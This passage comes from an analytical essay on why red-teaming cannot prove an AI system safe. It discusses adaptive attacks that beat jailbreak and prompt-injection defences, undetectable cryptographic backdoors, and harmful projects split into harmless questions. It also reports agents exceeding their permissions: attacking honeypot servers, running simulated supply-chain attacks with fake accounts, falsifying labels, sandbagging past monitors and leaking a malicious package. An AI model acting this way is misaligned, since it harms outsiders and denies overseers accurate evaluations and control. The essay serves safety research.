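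Estimates of the remaining risk can also be too high when failures come in groups. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe a hypothetical program in which the 100th run enters an unexplored section and touches about 1,000 new pieces of code. The standard method divides those by the 100 runs and gives an impossible "probability" of about 10. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that reached code no other run reached, which gives 3 per cent. On real software, their estimate had about a fifth of the standard method's median error. Red-teamers would face the same problem if one jailbreak exposed a dozen kinds of harmful answer, and they could address it by counting the jailbreak once.

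### How to word a null result

In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme says that a security assessor who finds nothing could certify an estimated risk for an attacker with similar or fewer resources and no better a fuzzer. The estimate covers only failures that the assessor's tools could both trigger and recognise. For an AI system, the certificate also needs to state the version tested and the dates of testing.

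A company might, for example, have ten pairs of professional jailbreakers test a named version of its model, with the safeguards that customers get, between 2 and 13 November 2026. The pairs would work separately, each with ordinary customer access and 40 hours. If none found a universal jailbreak for biology, the company should report that result and these conditions, along with how often similar pairs broke a reference system with known weaknesses. Readers could then conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that such a pair would succeed less than 26 per cent of the time against that version, but they could conclude nothing about a group that had six months.

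Published reports rarely contain enough detail to interpret a result this way. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents gave the information needed to judge whether the trials were independent. Developers already have most of these numbers when they finish a test, so publishing them would take little extra work.

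Some failures are so rare that better reporting wouldn't help. Kaur calculates that if a model fails less than about once in 70,000 requests, even 100,000 trials without a failure would shift the odds between that rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two. When a catastrophic harm might be this rare, Kaur recommends that the developer say plainly that a clean benchmark cannot certify safety, and name the other evidence it relies on.

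## Why red-teaming cannot prove the worst case safe

Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that none does, as CSET points out. One working jailbreak proves that a system can fail, but however many attempts fail, another might still work. CSET adds that, as in ordinary computer security, a red team measures how secure a system is but doesn't make it more secure.

Testers can't try every possible input. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible messages of 20 tokens, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Statistical bounds on the failure rate don't help much either, because they apply only to inputs sampled the same way as the test inputs.

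An attacker needs only one of those messages and can search for it intelligently. Nasr and colleagues mention an attack program that builds a 20-token attack in 500 rounds of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries. They include it among methods they consider slow and expensive.

Testing has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that models recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them more often than before, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

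A clean result is still evidence, but its strength depends on whether the testers used the attacks that a determined opponent would use.

### Defences that fell to adaptive attackers

In October 2025, Nasr's team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had mostly tested with fixed lists of old attacks or search programs not adjusted to the defence. For each defence, Nasr's team chose the adaptive attack it expected to work best, and the success rate rose above 90 per cent for most of the 12.

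The simplest defences add instructions to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after any untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against two of these defences, but attacks adapted to them succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Training a model on known attacks did no better. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 2 to 96 per cent against one such defence, and another failed on every test case. Researchers had found years earlier that training image classifiers on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones.

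Four of the defences were filters that scan text for attacks. Adapted attacks beat three of them more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth 71 per cent. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of harmless text.

The last two defences relied on a check that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about. Against one of them, the attack program succeeded 76 per cent of the time without details of the defence, and 95 per cent once the researchers provided them.

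These attackers had plenty of computing power, and the program that attacked the filters had access to each filter's confidence score, advantages that a real attacker might lack. Most of the defences were academic proposals, which the researchers tested one at a time, although they report that combining several filters didn't stop the attacks. The classifiers that Anthropic described in 2026 have held up much better. So some defences may hold, but the study shows that a near-zero success rate for a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence that a defence is safe. The researchers conclude that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and only after the testers have tried as hard as possible to break it.

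### Triggers that testers cannot find

Adaptive attackers do well because a failed attempt often gives them a hint about what to try next, but some failures would give no hints.

A model could behave well unless its input contains the two prime factors of a particular 617-digit number. A computer can check a proposed pair almost instantly by multiplying them, but nobody has publicly shown a practical way to factor a well-chosen number that long. The dangerous input exists, and whoever chose the number may know it, but a red team could test for years without finding it. A nearly correct guess would give the team no clue, because the model would respond to it as it does to any other text.

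The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger discussed this problem in 2019, in essays about guaranteeing a model's behaviour in the worst case. Developers often search for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model to handle them properly, but this can't remove a failure if nobody can generate the input that triggers it. One solution is for the tester to describe the input without producing it ("a message that contains the factors") and then work out from the model's internals how it would respond. The tester wouldn't have to break the cryptography, but would need a much better understanding of large models' internals than anyone has now.

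### Undetectable backdoors

A dishonest developer could build such a trigger on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model to decide on loans. The bank tests the model on applications it kept back, and the model does well. But the company has built in a backdoor, and it secretly offers to tell applicants, for a fee, how to change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan.

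The backdoor uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key lets anyone check them but not forge them. The company adds a signature check to the model. If the minor details of an application encode a valid signature, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly as before. Testers who can only submit applications to the model would have to forge a signature to find even one case where it misbehaves. Studying some of the doctored applications wouldn't enable them to make new ones. The method works on any model, and the backdoor can survive further training by the bank.

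Testers who can inspect the model's code and weights might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore designed a second kind of backdoor, in which the company uses the agreed training method and data but secretly rigs the random numbers that training starts from. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can tell the resulting model from a clean one, even if the testers see the weights, the data and the random numbers. The researchers proved this only for two simple types of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer, so the proof does not show that a backdoor in a commercial chatbot could be this well hidden.

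An outsider who can only tamper with some of the training data has much less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who adds examples labelled so that the model learns to respond to a trigger. If the model can learn to recognise the trigger from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. A trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the model. Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters supported this. Attacker and defender both succeeded when the trigger depended on a simple secret, and both did no better than chance when it depended on a cryptographically hard one.

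Kaneko's result doesn't cover backdoors that someone writes directly into the weights or plants through the random numbers used in training. It also assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger, but a red team that has found nothing has no such examples.

Testing can't rule out a backdoor in a model from an untrusted source. Goldwasser's team suggests checking the training instead. The developer would prove that it ran the agreed procedure, with random numbers it didn't choose. This takes considerably more computing than ordinary training, and it requires the customer to specify the whole procedure in advance, which a customer who is paying for expertise usually can't do.

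### Whether the cryptographic assumptions still hold

Nobody has proved that the problems behind these backdoors cannot be solved efficiently. Cryptographers assume they cannot because many people have tried and failed, but in 2026 AI models began to find attacks that people had missed.

Digital signatures have had the most public setbacks. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, meaning one designed to resist quantum computers. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret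 scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the leading labs have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

But the backdoor in the bank's model needs only one secure signature scheme, and the person who plants it can choose which. The problems with HAWK therefore rule out only the backdoors that rely on it.

The rigged random numbers rely on different problems. One version uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices far faster than cryptographers had thought possible. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the speed-up appears only for structures much larger than those in use, so it offers no practical attack. More importantly, the backdoor relies on lattices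 without that structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a group of cryptographers who reviewed the work, reports no better attack on unstructured lattices and says that other findings in the same collection strengthen the case for them. However, CIRG expects the attack on structured lattices to improve soon.

The other version uses the planted clique problem. In a random network of a million people, where each pair has an even chance of being friends, the largest group in which everyone is friends with everyone else has fewer than 40 members. Suppose someone secretly adds friendships to create a larger group. Known fast methods can find it if it has around 1,000 members, the square root of a million. Decades of work have produced no fast method for finding far smaller groups, according to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting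 and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026).

The assumptions were therefore still unbroken in early December 2026, but AI found several unexpected attacks that year, which is a reason to be less confident in them. If one of the assumptions failed, model testers would benefit, because someone who could forge the signatures in the bank's model could find its triggers.

### Harm split across harmless requests

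A user can also get help with something harmful without sending any request that a safeguard ought to refuse. Suppose a harmful project has ten steps, and each requires only the answer to a question that students or engineers ask every day. A filter that checks one message at a time, using only its text, must treat the attacker's question the same as a student's identical question. If the developer wants students to get answers to these questions, the attacker will get answers to all ten too.

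This argument assumes that each request is harmless by itself and that the filter can't connect the requests, but it doesn't involve cryptography. Account-level monitoring can sometimes connect them, but the attacker can spread the questions over several accounts or several companies' models and look up the rest in a textbook, so that no company sees more than a few ordinary questions.

Even red-teamers who score a whole conversation might struggle to judge how much harm ten seemingly harmless answers add up to. CSET points out that how much a model helps a cyberattacker depends partly on the attacker's expertise and on the network under attack, and testers learn nothing about the network by testing the model alone.

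People who can divide a weapons project into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers correctly already know a lot about the subject, so the model probably gives them less uplift than it would give a novice who could ask for the whole plan. This is somewhat reassuring, but a novice might use a weaker model without safeguards to divide the project.

### What formal certification proves

For some questions, a mathematical proof can cover every possible attack of a given kind, which testing can't. The best-known examples concern small changes to an input, such as faint noise that makes an image classifier misidentify a stop sign.

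In a method called randomised smoothing, the defender adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins a share p of the votes, and p is more than half, no change to the image smaller than R can alter the result:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the amount of noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. The defender estimates p by sampling, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong, but otherwise it holds against any attacker.

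The guarantee covers only very small changes, though. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, which in this example run from 0 to 1. If an attacker spreads a change of size 1.16 evenly over all of them, each number moves by about 0.003, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. A visible sticker on the stop sign may be well outside the certified range.

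Similar proofs exist for text. Suppose a filter checks each message both as written and with 1 to 20 tokens removed from the end, and blocks the message if any version fails the check. If a harmful request fails as written, the filter will also block that request with any 20 tokens added to the end, because one of the shortened versions is the original request. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this proof rules out 10^100 attacks. It doesn't rule out attacks that reword the request, translate it or split it up.

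Goldwasser and colleagues found a further obstacle to certifying a finished model. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in a training method that always produces perfectly robust classifiers, they can produce a backdoored classifier that no efficient test can tell from a robust one, even though a small change to any input flips its answer. An efficient certifier that approved the robust classifier would also approve the backdoored one, so a certifier that never approved a backdoored classifier would have to reject both.

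Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it replaces the classifier with a vote over its outputs on noisy copies of the input, and certifies that vote. But the defender must know roughly how much the backdoor changes an input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and adding enough noise to cancel them may make the classifier useless even on unaltered inputs.

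More computing power wouldn't extend such proofs to the harms that worry people most, because a proof needs an exact statement of what must never happen, and nobody has one for "helps someone make a weapon". A certificate can show that a filter will classify similar messages the same way, but someone still has to decide whether that classification is right. Similar wording is also a poor guide to similar meaning, since adding "not" to a sentence can reverse the right classification.

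Proof is more promising when the rule concerns what an agent may do. If the software around an agent has no function for sending money and no flaws that let the agent bypass it, no jailbreak will make the agent send money. CSET suggests that some exercises tightly restrict what a model can do and use red-teaming to help decide where the limits should be. However, an agent with fewer permissions can do less useful work.

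### Security without proof

People bank online even though nobody has proved that the encryption behind it is secure. The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI says that cryptographic systems usually "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". On this view, demanding proof from AI developers holds them to a standard that no other part of computer security meets. A safeguard is useful if it makes attacks not worth the effort or money.

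I think this reply is right for most misuse. A fraudster who expects to make $5,000 won't spend $14,000 on a jailbreak, and will probably try a different model or a different crime. When the UK AI Security Institute's experts need seven hours to break a model instead of ten minutes, most casual attackers will give up, and the developer has more time to notice the ones who don't. Nasr's team broke every filter it tested, but still considers filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. The reply works best when a criminal has to succeed many times to do much damage, and the developer can spot the first successes and fix the weakness before the damage grows.

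AI safeguards compare poorly with cryptography. Cryptographers publish their designs and let the whole field attack them for years, while AI developers may replace a classifier within months and keep its details private. AI safeguards also take far less work to break. Nasr and colleagues say that a defence shouldn't count as secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. CIRG asks AI labs that test cryptography to publish what they tried, what resisted attack and how much effort they spent, but AI developers rarely publish that much about attacks on their own safeguards.

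Even cryptography's long record of testing had not revealed the weaknesses that the two companies announced in December, although they had always been there in the underlying mathematics. Companies and governments can move to new standards, but that won't protect messages that someone has already copied. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports a warning from the National Security Agency that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now so that they can read it later.

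Some harms from AI can't be undone, and for those, making attacks harder may not be enough. Suppose 200 people try to get a model's help with a biological weapon, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards. The chance that at least one succeeds is 87 per cent. If better safeguards cut each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the overall chance falls to 18 per cent, which is still far too high if a single success could kill thousands of people. A well-funded group might also not care what the attack costs. The developer therefore needs some reason to believe that a successful attack wouldn't lead to disaster, such as evidence that even without safeguards, the model couldn't provide the help attackers lack.

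## Failures that come from the model itself

A jailbreak needs an attacker, but an AI agent can also do damage while working for a user who asked for nothing harmful. It may exceed its authority, cheat on a task or report work that it hasn't done. A list of harmful requests won't reveal this behavior, so testers give the model a legitimate task, put an obstacle in the way, leave a forbidden way around it and record what the model does.

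OpenAI built several tests for such failures in GPT-6 Astra. In one, a second model has just blocked a command as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, tried to get round the block in 5 per cent of runs at its maximum reasoning effort, mostly by sending nearly the same command again. Astra never tried to get round it. In another test, which used a more ordinary obstacle such as an "access denied" error, Sol looked for a way round in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent.

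Tests for failures that come from the model itself are harder to grade than jailbreak tests. Nearly everyone agrees that a model shouldn't write ransomware for a stranger, but whether an agent may use a password it finds in a settings file depends on what its user authorised, and users seldom spell that out. The worst case also doesn't require an adversary searching for an input that makes the agent misbehave. An agent that works alone for hours, with access to other people's systems, may come across an opportunity to misbehave that no tester thought of.

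### OpenAI's honeypot test

In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy set up to attract intruders. OpenAI based its test on ExploitGym, the academic set of capture-the-flag puzzles its agents had been working on when they broke into Hugging Face.

The researchers kept only the hardest puzzles, so that honest attempts would nearly always fail. They then hid a second flag, or secret string of text, in the software surrounding the puzzle, for example on an internal server that distributes code packages, and gave that server a security flaw. Breaking into the server took about as much work as solving one of the easier ExploitGym puzzles, so a model could hardly do it by accident. OpenAI expected a well-behaved model to leave the server alone, even if no rule prohibited attacking it and its legitimate attempts kept failing. The production safeguards only observed the model's actions, so nothing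 would interrupt an attack.

OpenAI's announcement of 1 September 2026 gives Sol's rate of attacks on the decoys as 56 per cent. The system card, published two days later, gives 55.4 per cent at maximum reasoning effort, and OpenAI's launch post gives 48 per cent for what appears to be the same test. The figures may differ because of different settings or batches of runs. Astra's rate is zero in all three sources.

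The 56 per cent shows that Sol, when stuck on a hacking task, attacked the surrounding infrastructure more often than not. It doesn't show how often Sol would do so in ordinary work, because OpenAI chose nearly hopeless puzzles, told the model to develop exploits and removed the safeguards that customers' versions have. In its own cyber tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that Sol took banned shortcuts in 12.6 per cent of 475 runs, and that the rates for four other models were between 7.8 and 14.1 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). When asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

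Inability to break into the server can't explain Astra's score of zero, because Astra is the better hacker of the two and solved 1.3 per cent of the main puzzles, which were harder than the decoys. OpenAI also didn't train it on honeypots made to resemble this test. Its training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, so the zero is some evidence that the effect of that training carried over to an unfamiliar setting.

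The result covers only two planted services in one kind of task, and OpenAI says that it provides limited evidence about anything else. The upper limit on the true rate also depends on the number of runs. By the rule of three, 300 clean runs would not rule out a rate as high as 1 per cent. In its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, Astra often considered whether the task was deliberately impossible, and a model that suspects a trap might avoid it for that reason alone.

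### The UK institute's simulated attacks

UK AISI also tested Astra before release and got a very different result, reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The model again had a difficult hacking task, but this time internet access seemed to be on by accident, so the tempting targets belonged to outsiders. The agent could not reach any real network, because other AI models simulated every system it touched. AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt without them.

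In a supply-chain attack, the attacker adds malicious code to software that other people will install. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that Sol completed such an attack in 6.3 per cent of runs and that GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests. Astra typically wrote malicious code for a simulated open-source project and invented people to submit it. In some runs, it argued against security reviewers who had correctly identified the problem.

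Sol looks far more dangerous than Astra in the honeypot test but less dangerous here, so a developer who had run only one of the tests would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about which model stays within its limits. The reversal may be partly due to ability, since these figures count completed attacks and a weaker model might start one and fail.

The wording of the task strongly affected how often Astra misbehaved. According to the system card, it misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. In a separate comparison, AISI took the ten scenarios most likely to trigger an attack and told the model more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. All these rates depend on the scenarios and the prompt, so none is Astra's true rate. But the drops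 suggest that Astra often assumed that whatever it wasn't told to avoid was allowed, which a developer can partly fix with one clear sentence.

Misunderstanding the rules doesn't explain every failure. In a subset of scenarios likely to provoke an attack, Astra's reasoning covered the limits of the task every time, and Astra requested the user's permission in 81 per cent of cases. The only reply was an automated instruction to use its best judgement. Astra went ahead in 27 per cent of cases, sometimes after noting that no human had written the reply.

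AISI's main reservation is that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has worked out that nobody can be harmed, the results are much weaker evidence about real systems.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make test results misleading. A model may behave better than usual because it expects to be graded, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

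Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. In one of its six test environments, a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. Apollo concluded that its low counts of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the testing period was short and Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. It did so in 41.1 per cent of samples at the second-highest effort setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6 per cent at the highest.

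Astra's stated awareness of tests could hide only a little falsification. If 50.6 per cent of the labelling runs mentioned a test, and Astra was honest in all of those only because it had noticed, its falsification rate in the other runs would be about 0.34 per cent instead of 0.17, still a small fraction of Sol's. The greater worry is that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and nobody knows how to count those cases. OpenAI has a second model read the reasoning and judge whether good behaviour seemed to follow from thoughts about graders or monitors, but acknowledges that this judgement can't establish the cause.

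Bad behaviour is harder to dismiss as a response to a simulation, because models also call real settings simulations. In July 2026, agents targeted real people while UK AISI was running cyber tests with live internet access. UK AISI found 19 actions beyond the permitted limits in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by Sol. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and set up fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. Here too, the agents had to infer some of the limits. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, while live access let the agents download tools.

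*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar but weaker results. The researchers recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, and it means Astra's simulated attacks deserve more weight than its zero in the honeypot test.

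### Deliberate underperformance

A model can also mislead testers by deliberately doing worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. If it fails a hacking puzzle on purpose, it gets the same score as a model that can't solve the puzzle, and its developer may then choose safeguards too weak for what it can do.

OpenAI tested whether it would notice deliberate underperformance by instructing Astra to underperform. The model was able to do so undetected, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). In a passage of the system card quoted by Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI, OpenAI wrote that if Astra were to try this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". This doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being told to. For hacking, the danger was limited because OpenAI had already placed Astra at its highest level, so hidden skill couldn't have raised the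 rating. Undetected underperformance would matter far more for a model that scored just below a threshold.

Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, publicly reported being "very worried" that Astra was already holding back on safety-related tasks it didn't like. Before the release, AISI looked for sabotage of safety research in a simulated AI company and found none. But two months after the release, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Astra had underperformed on safety research and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it.

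This affects red-teaming directly when the attacker is itself a model. An attacker that doesn't try hard will find fewer jailbreaks, making its target look more robust than it is. Running the attacker against a system with known weaknesses, as Kaur recommends for human teams, would expose some of this lack of effort if the attacker makes the same effort against both systems.

### Bringing tests closer to real use

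Making a test more realistic can make it more convincing but also dangerous. AISI's July tests were realistic because they gave models access to the real internet, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that such access is no longer standard at AISI. Full simulation is safe, but it leaves mistakes that a model can find.

OpenAI's alternative is to build tests from real usage. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and kept each conversation up to the last turn. Astra and Sol then each wrote a new ending, with a simulator supplying the responses of any tools they used. To check realism, OpenAI showed another model the original and the Astra version side by side and asked which was real. That model picked the Astra version 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean that it couldn't tell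 them apart.

Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct and Sol received 73. Serious misconduct meant something that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read messages. The test was meant to solve the problem of models recognising that they are being tested, but Astra's reasoning still showed this awareness in 9.6 per cent of tasks and Sol's in 2.8 per cent. In tasks where neither model voiced such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol.

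This is better evidence about everyday coding than the honeypot test, because no one designed the tasks to provoke a failure. But each model supplied only the final turn, so misconduct that builds up over many turns might not appear. OpenAI also identified misconduct from the chain of thought, and in its other tests Astra's chain of thought was less revealing than Sol's, so Astra's count may be too low. Neither model was flagged at the most severe level, which covers actions that are part of a wider harmful plan. Even if the monitor missed nothing and the tasks were independent, 54,218 tasks without such a flag could rule out only rates of these actions above about one in 18,000.

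Researchers can also change the evidence a model sees and check whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this after another incident, in which a faulty set-up gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test and the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed the package. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first accepted that the model believed this. Researchers then reran the model from various points in the record, with stronger signs that the systems were real. It acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that were shown the same outputs without the preceding task were much more likely to recognise them as real.

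Anthropic also analyzed the model's internal activations. These analyses "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. If such analysis were reliable, it could reveal when a model recognizes a test without saying so or deliberately underperforms. For now, it supports conclusions that researchers reach by other means, and a developer couldn't clear a model for release based on it alone.

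The only direct way to check whether a test predicts real behaviour is to compare the two. Anthropic did this and found that its audits before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has now added one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying their results to real systems. It calls building representative tests an open research problem.

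Real failures in comparable conditions are also too few to calibrate a simulation. Sol exceeded its limits in one of its 35 runs during AISI's July tests, about 3 per cent, and in 6.3 per cent of the later simulations. These rates are hard to compare because one event in 35 is compatible with any rate from below 0.1 to about 15 per cent, and the two exercises counted different things. Larger samples come only from monitoring models in use. The most worrying behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, appeared only during monitored use inside the company, after a 24-hour review had allowed that use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before deployment remains necessary but that developers should rely more on staged releases and monitoring during use.

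## Testing safeguards after release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within four weeks, the company had updated some of its alignment tests and built a new line of always-on agents, called dots, on the model. A jailbreak test of the chatbot is weak evidence about the safety of these agents, even though they use the same model, because they run continuously and may read whatever strangers send them.

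Attackers also change their methods and share the ones that work. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) cites researchers who claimed to have got past a new system's safeguards a day after its release. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a red team found no way past a system's safeguards before that month, its result applies only to attackers who didn't have the technique.

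A result can also become too pessimistic if the developer later fixes the weakness. In *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, Woolslayer lists changes to models, guardrails and integrations, along with new data flows, as reasons to keep testing after launch. Woolslayer is policy counsel at HackerOne, which sells such testing, but the list is hard to dispute.

### From a report to a patch

Suppose a researcher reports that a certain kind of role-play gets a chatbot to help write malware. The developer's staff first have to reproduce the attack. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that each report name the system and the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, identify the policy that the output violates, and state how often the bad output appears. The frequency matters because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time,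 whereas most software bugs appear whenever someone repeats the same steps. If the role-play works on 30 per cent of tries, staff who try it once will wrongly dismiss the report 70 per cent of the time. If they try it ten times, that falls to about 3 per cent.

The staff then rate the attack's severity to decide how urgently to treat it, and choose which layer to change. They can usually adjust a classifier much faster than they can retrain the model. OpenAI's rapid-response programme works around the clock to investigate and address new findings. Its announcement doesn't give the typical time from report to fix, which would be the best measure of the programme's speed.

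After the patch, the developer adds the attack to its regression tests, which rerun attacks that worked before. OpenAI used these tests to check that Astra resisted the jailbreaks from its earlier rounds of testing. Each attack also needs to be rerun many times. If a patch cuts an attack's success rate from 30 to 2 per cent, a single rerun will miss the remaining weakness 98 per cent of the time. The developer would need about 150 reruns to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once.

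The staff also have to measure new false alarms. Suppose a service handles 10 million harmless conversations a day, and a stricter classifier raises the share it blocks from 0.05 to 0.1 per cent, which adds 5,000 blocked conversations a day. A test on 10,000 harmless conversations could easily miss the change, since it would produce about ten false alarms instead of five. A test on 200,000 would produce about 200 instead of 100, making the change easier to detect.

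Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that the safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended. They might interrupt work that had no obvious connection to cybersecurity, including long-running agent tasks. OpenAI planned to adjust them later. Loosening a safeguard can make old attacks work again, so the developer should rerun the regression tests afterward.

### One attack or the whole class

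A patch can block the exact attack described in a report while similar attacks still work. According to GAO, developers have blocked one well-known role-play prompt, but role-play can still succeed, especially when combined with other techniques. A developer that tested only the well-known prompt would have recorded the patch as successful.

To check for this, the developer can generate variants of the reported attack and patch the system using only some of them. Suppose it writes 200 variants and trains a classifier on 100. If the classifier then blocks 98 of those but only 40 of the other 100, it has mostly learned the wording of the training examples. OpenAI runs a similar test at a larger scale, testing each model on a fixed set of jailbreaks written by attacker models. Half of the jailbreaks come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use to produce training data.

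Redesigning a classifier is sometimes better than adding more known attacks to its training data. After attackers learned to disguise answers, Anthropic built a system that judges each answer together with the request. This addresses many disguises at once, including some that nobody has tried yet.

Regression scores can make a newer model look more robust than an older one when it isn't, because the attacks were chosen for beating the older model. Two equally robust models might each fail on 10 per cent of all possible attacks, with unrelated weaknesses. If a tester collects the attacks that beat the older model and runs them on both, the older model fails every time and the newer one resists 90 per cent. OpenAI says that lower scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected on its static jailbreak tests because the attacks were designed to break earlier models. New attackers give a fairer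 comparison. In another of OpenAI's tests, attackers that it had kept out of training adapt over several turns, and a model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it withstands all *n*. Astra also improved on its predecessors in this test, which is better evidence of progress than its score on old attacks.

The same caution applies to figures from 0DIN, a bounty programme that pays for jailbreaks and offers a scanner for finding them. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 0DIN runs its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model. It found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. The fall suggests real progress against known attacks, but some of it may come from patches to those particular attacks. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, and the suspension of Fable 5 in June cut its testing short,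 so 11 is a minimum.

Old tests eventually become too easy. OpenAI has dropped two sets of prompt-injection tests from its system cards because recent models pass nearly all of them. These tests no longer help much in comparing models, but the attacks are still worth rerunning internally, since a later update could make one of them work again.

### Where new findings come from

Internal automated attackers are easy to rerun on every version but less inventive than people. If the developer also trains the model against them, its score may rise partly because it has learned to resist those particular attackers.

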